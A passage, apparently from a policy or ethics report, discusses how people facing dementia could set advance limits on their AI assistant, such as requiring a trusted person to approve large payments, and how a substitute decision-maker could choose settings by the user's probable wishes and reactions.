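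People could then add protections for themselves. Jack, who expects to develop dementia, might decide now that from a certain date Yolanda, whom he trusts, must approve any payment over £500 that his assistant prepares. This would restrict him later, perhaps against his wishes at the time, and would raise the same difficulties as any advance directive, but he would have chosen the restriction himself.

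Some people will have left no such instructions and will be unable to say how they want the assistant to work, so someone else will have to choose the settings. Under the Committee's standard of best interpretation, that person would ask what the user would probably have wanted, which may differ from what reassures a worried relative. They would also treat the user's reactions as evidence. For example, if a woman keeps switching the device off, that may be the clearest way she can express her view of it.
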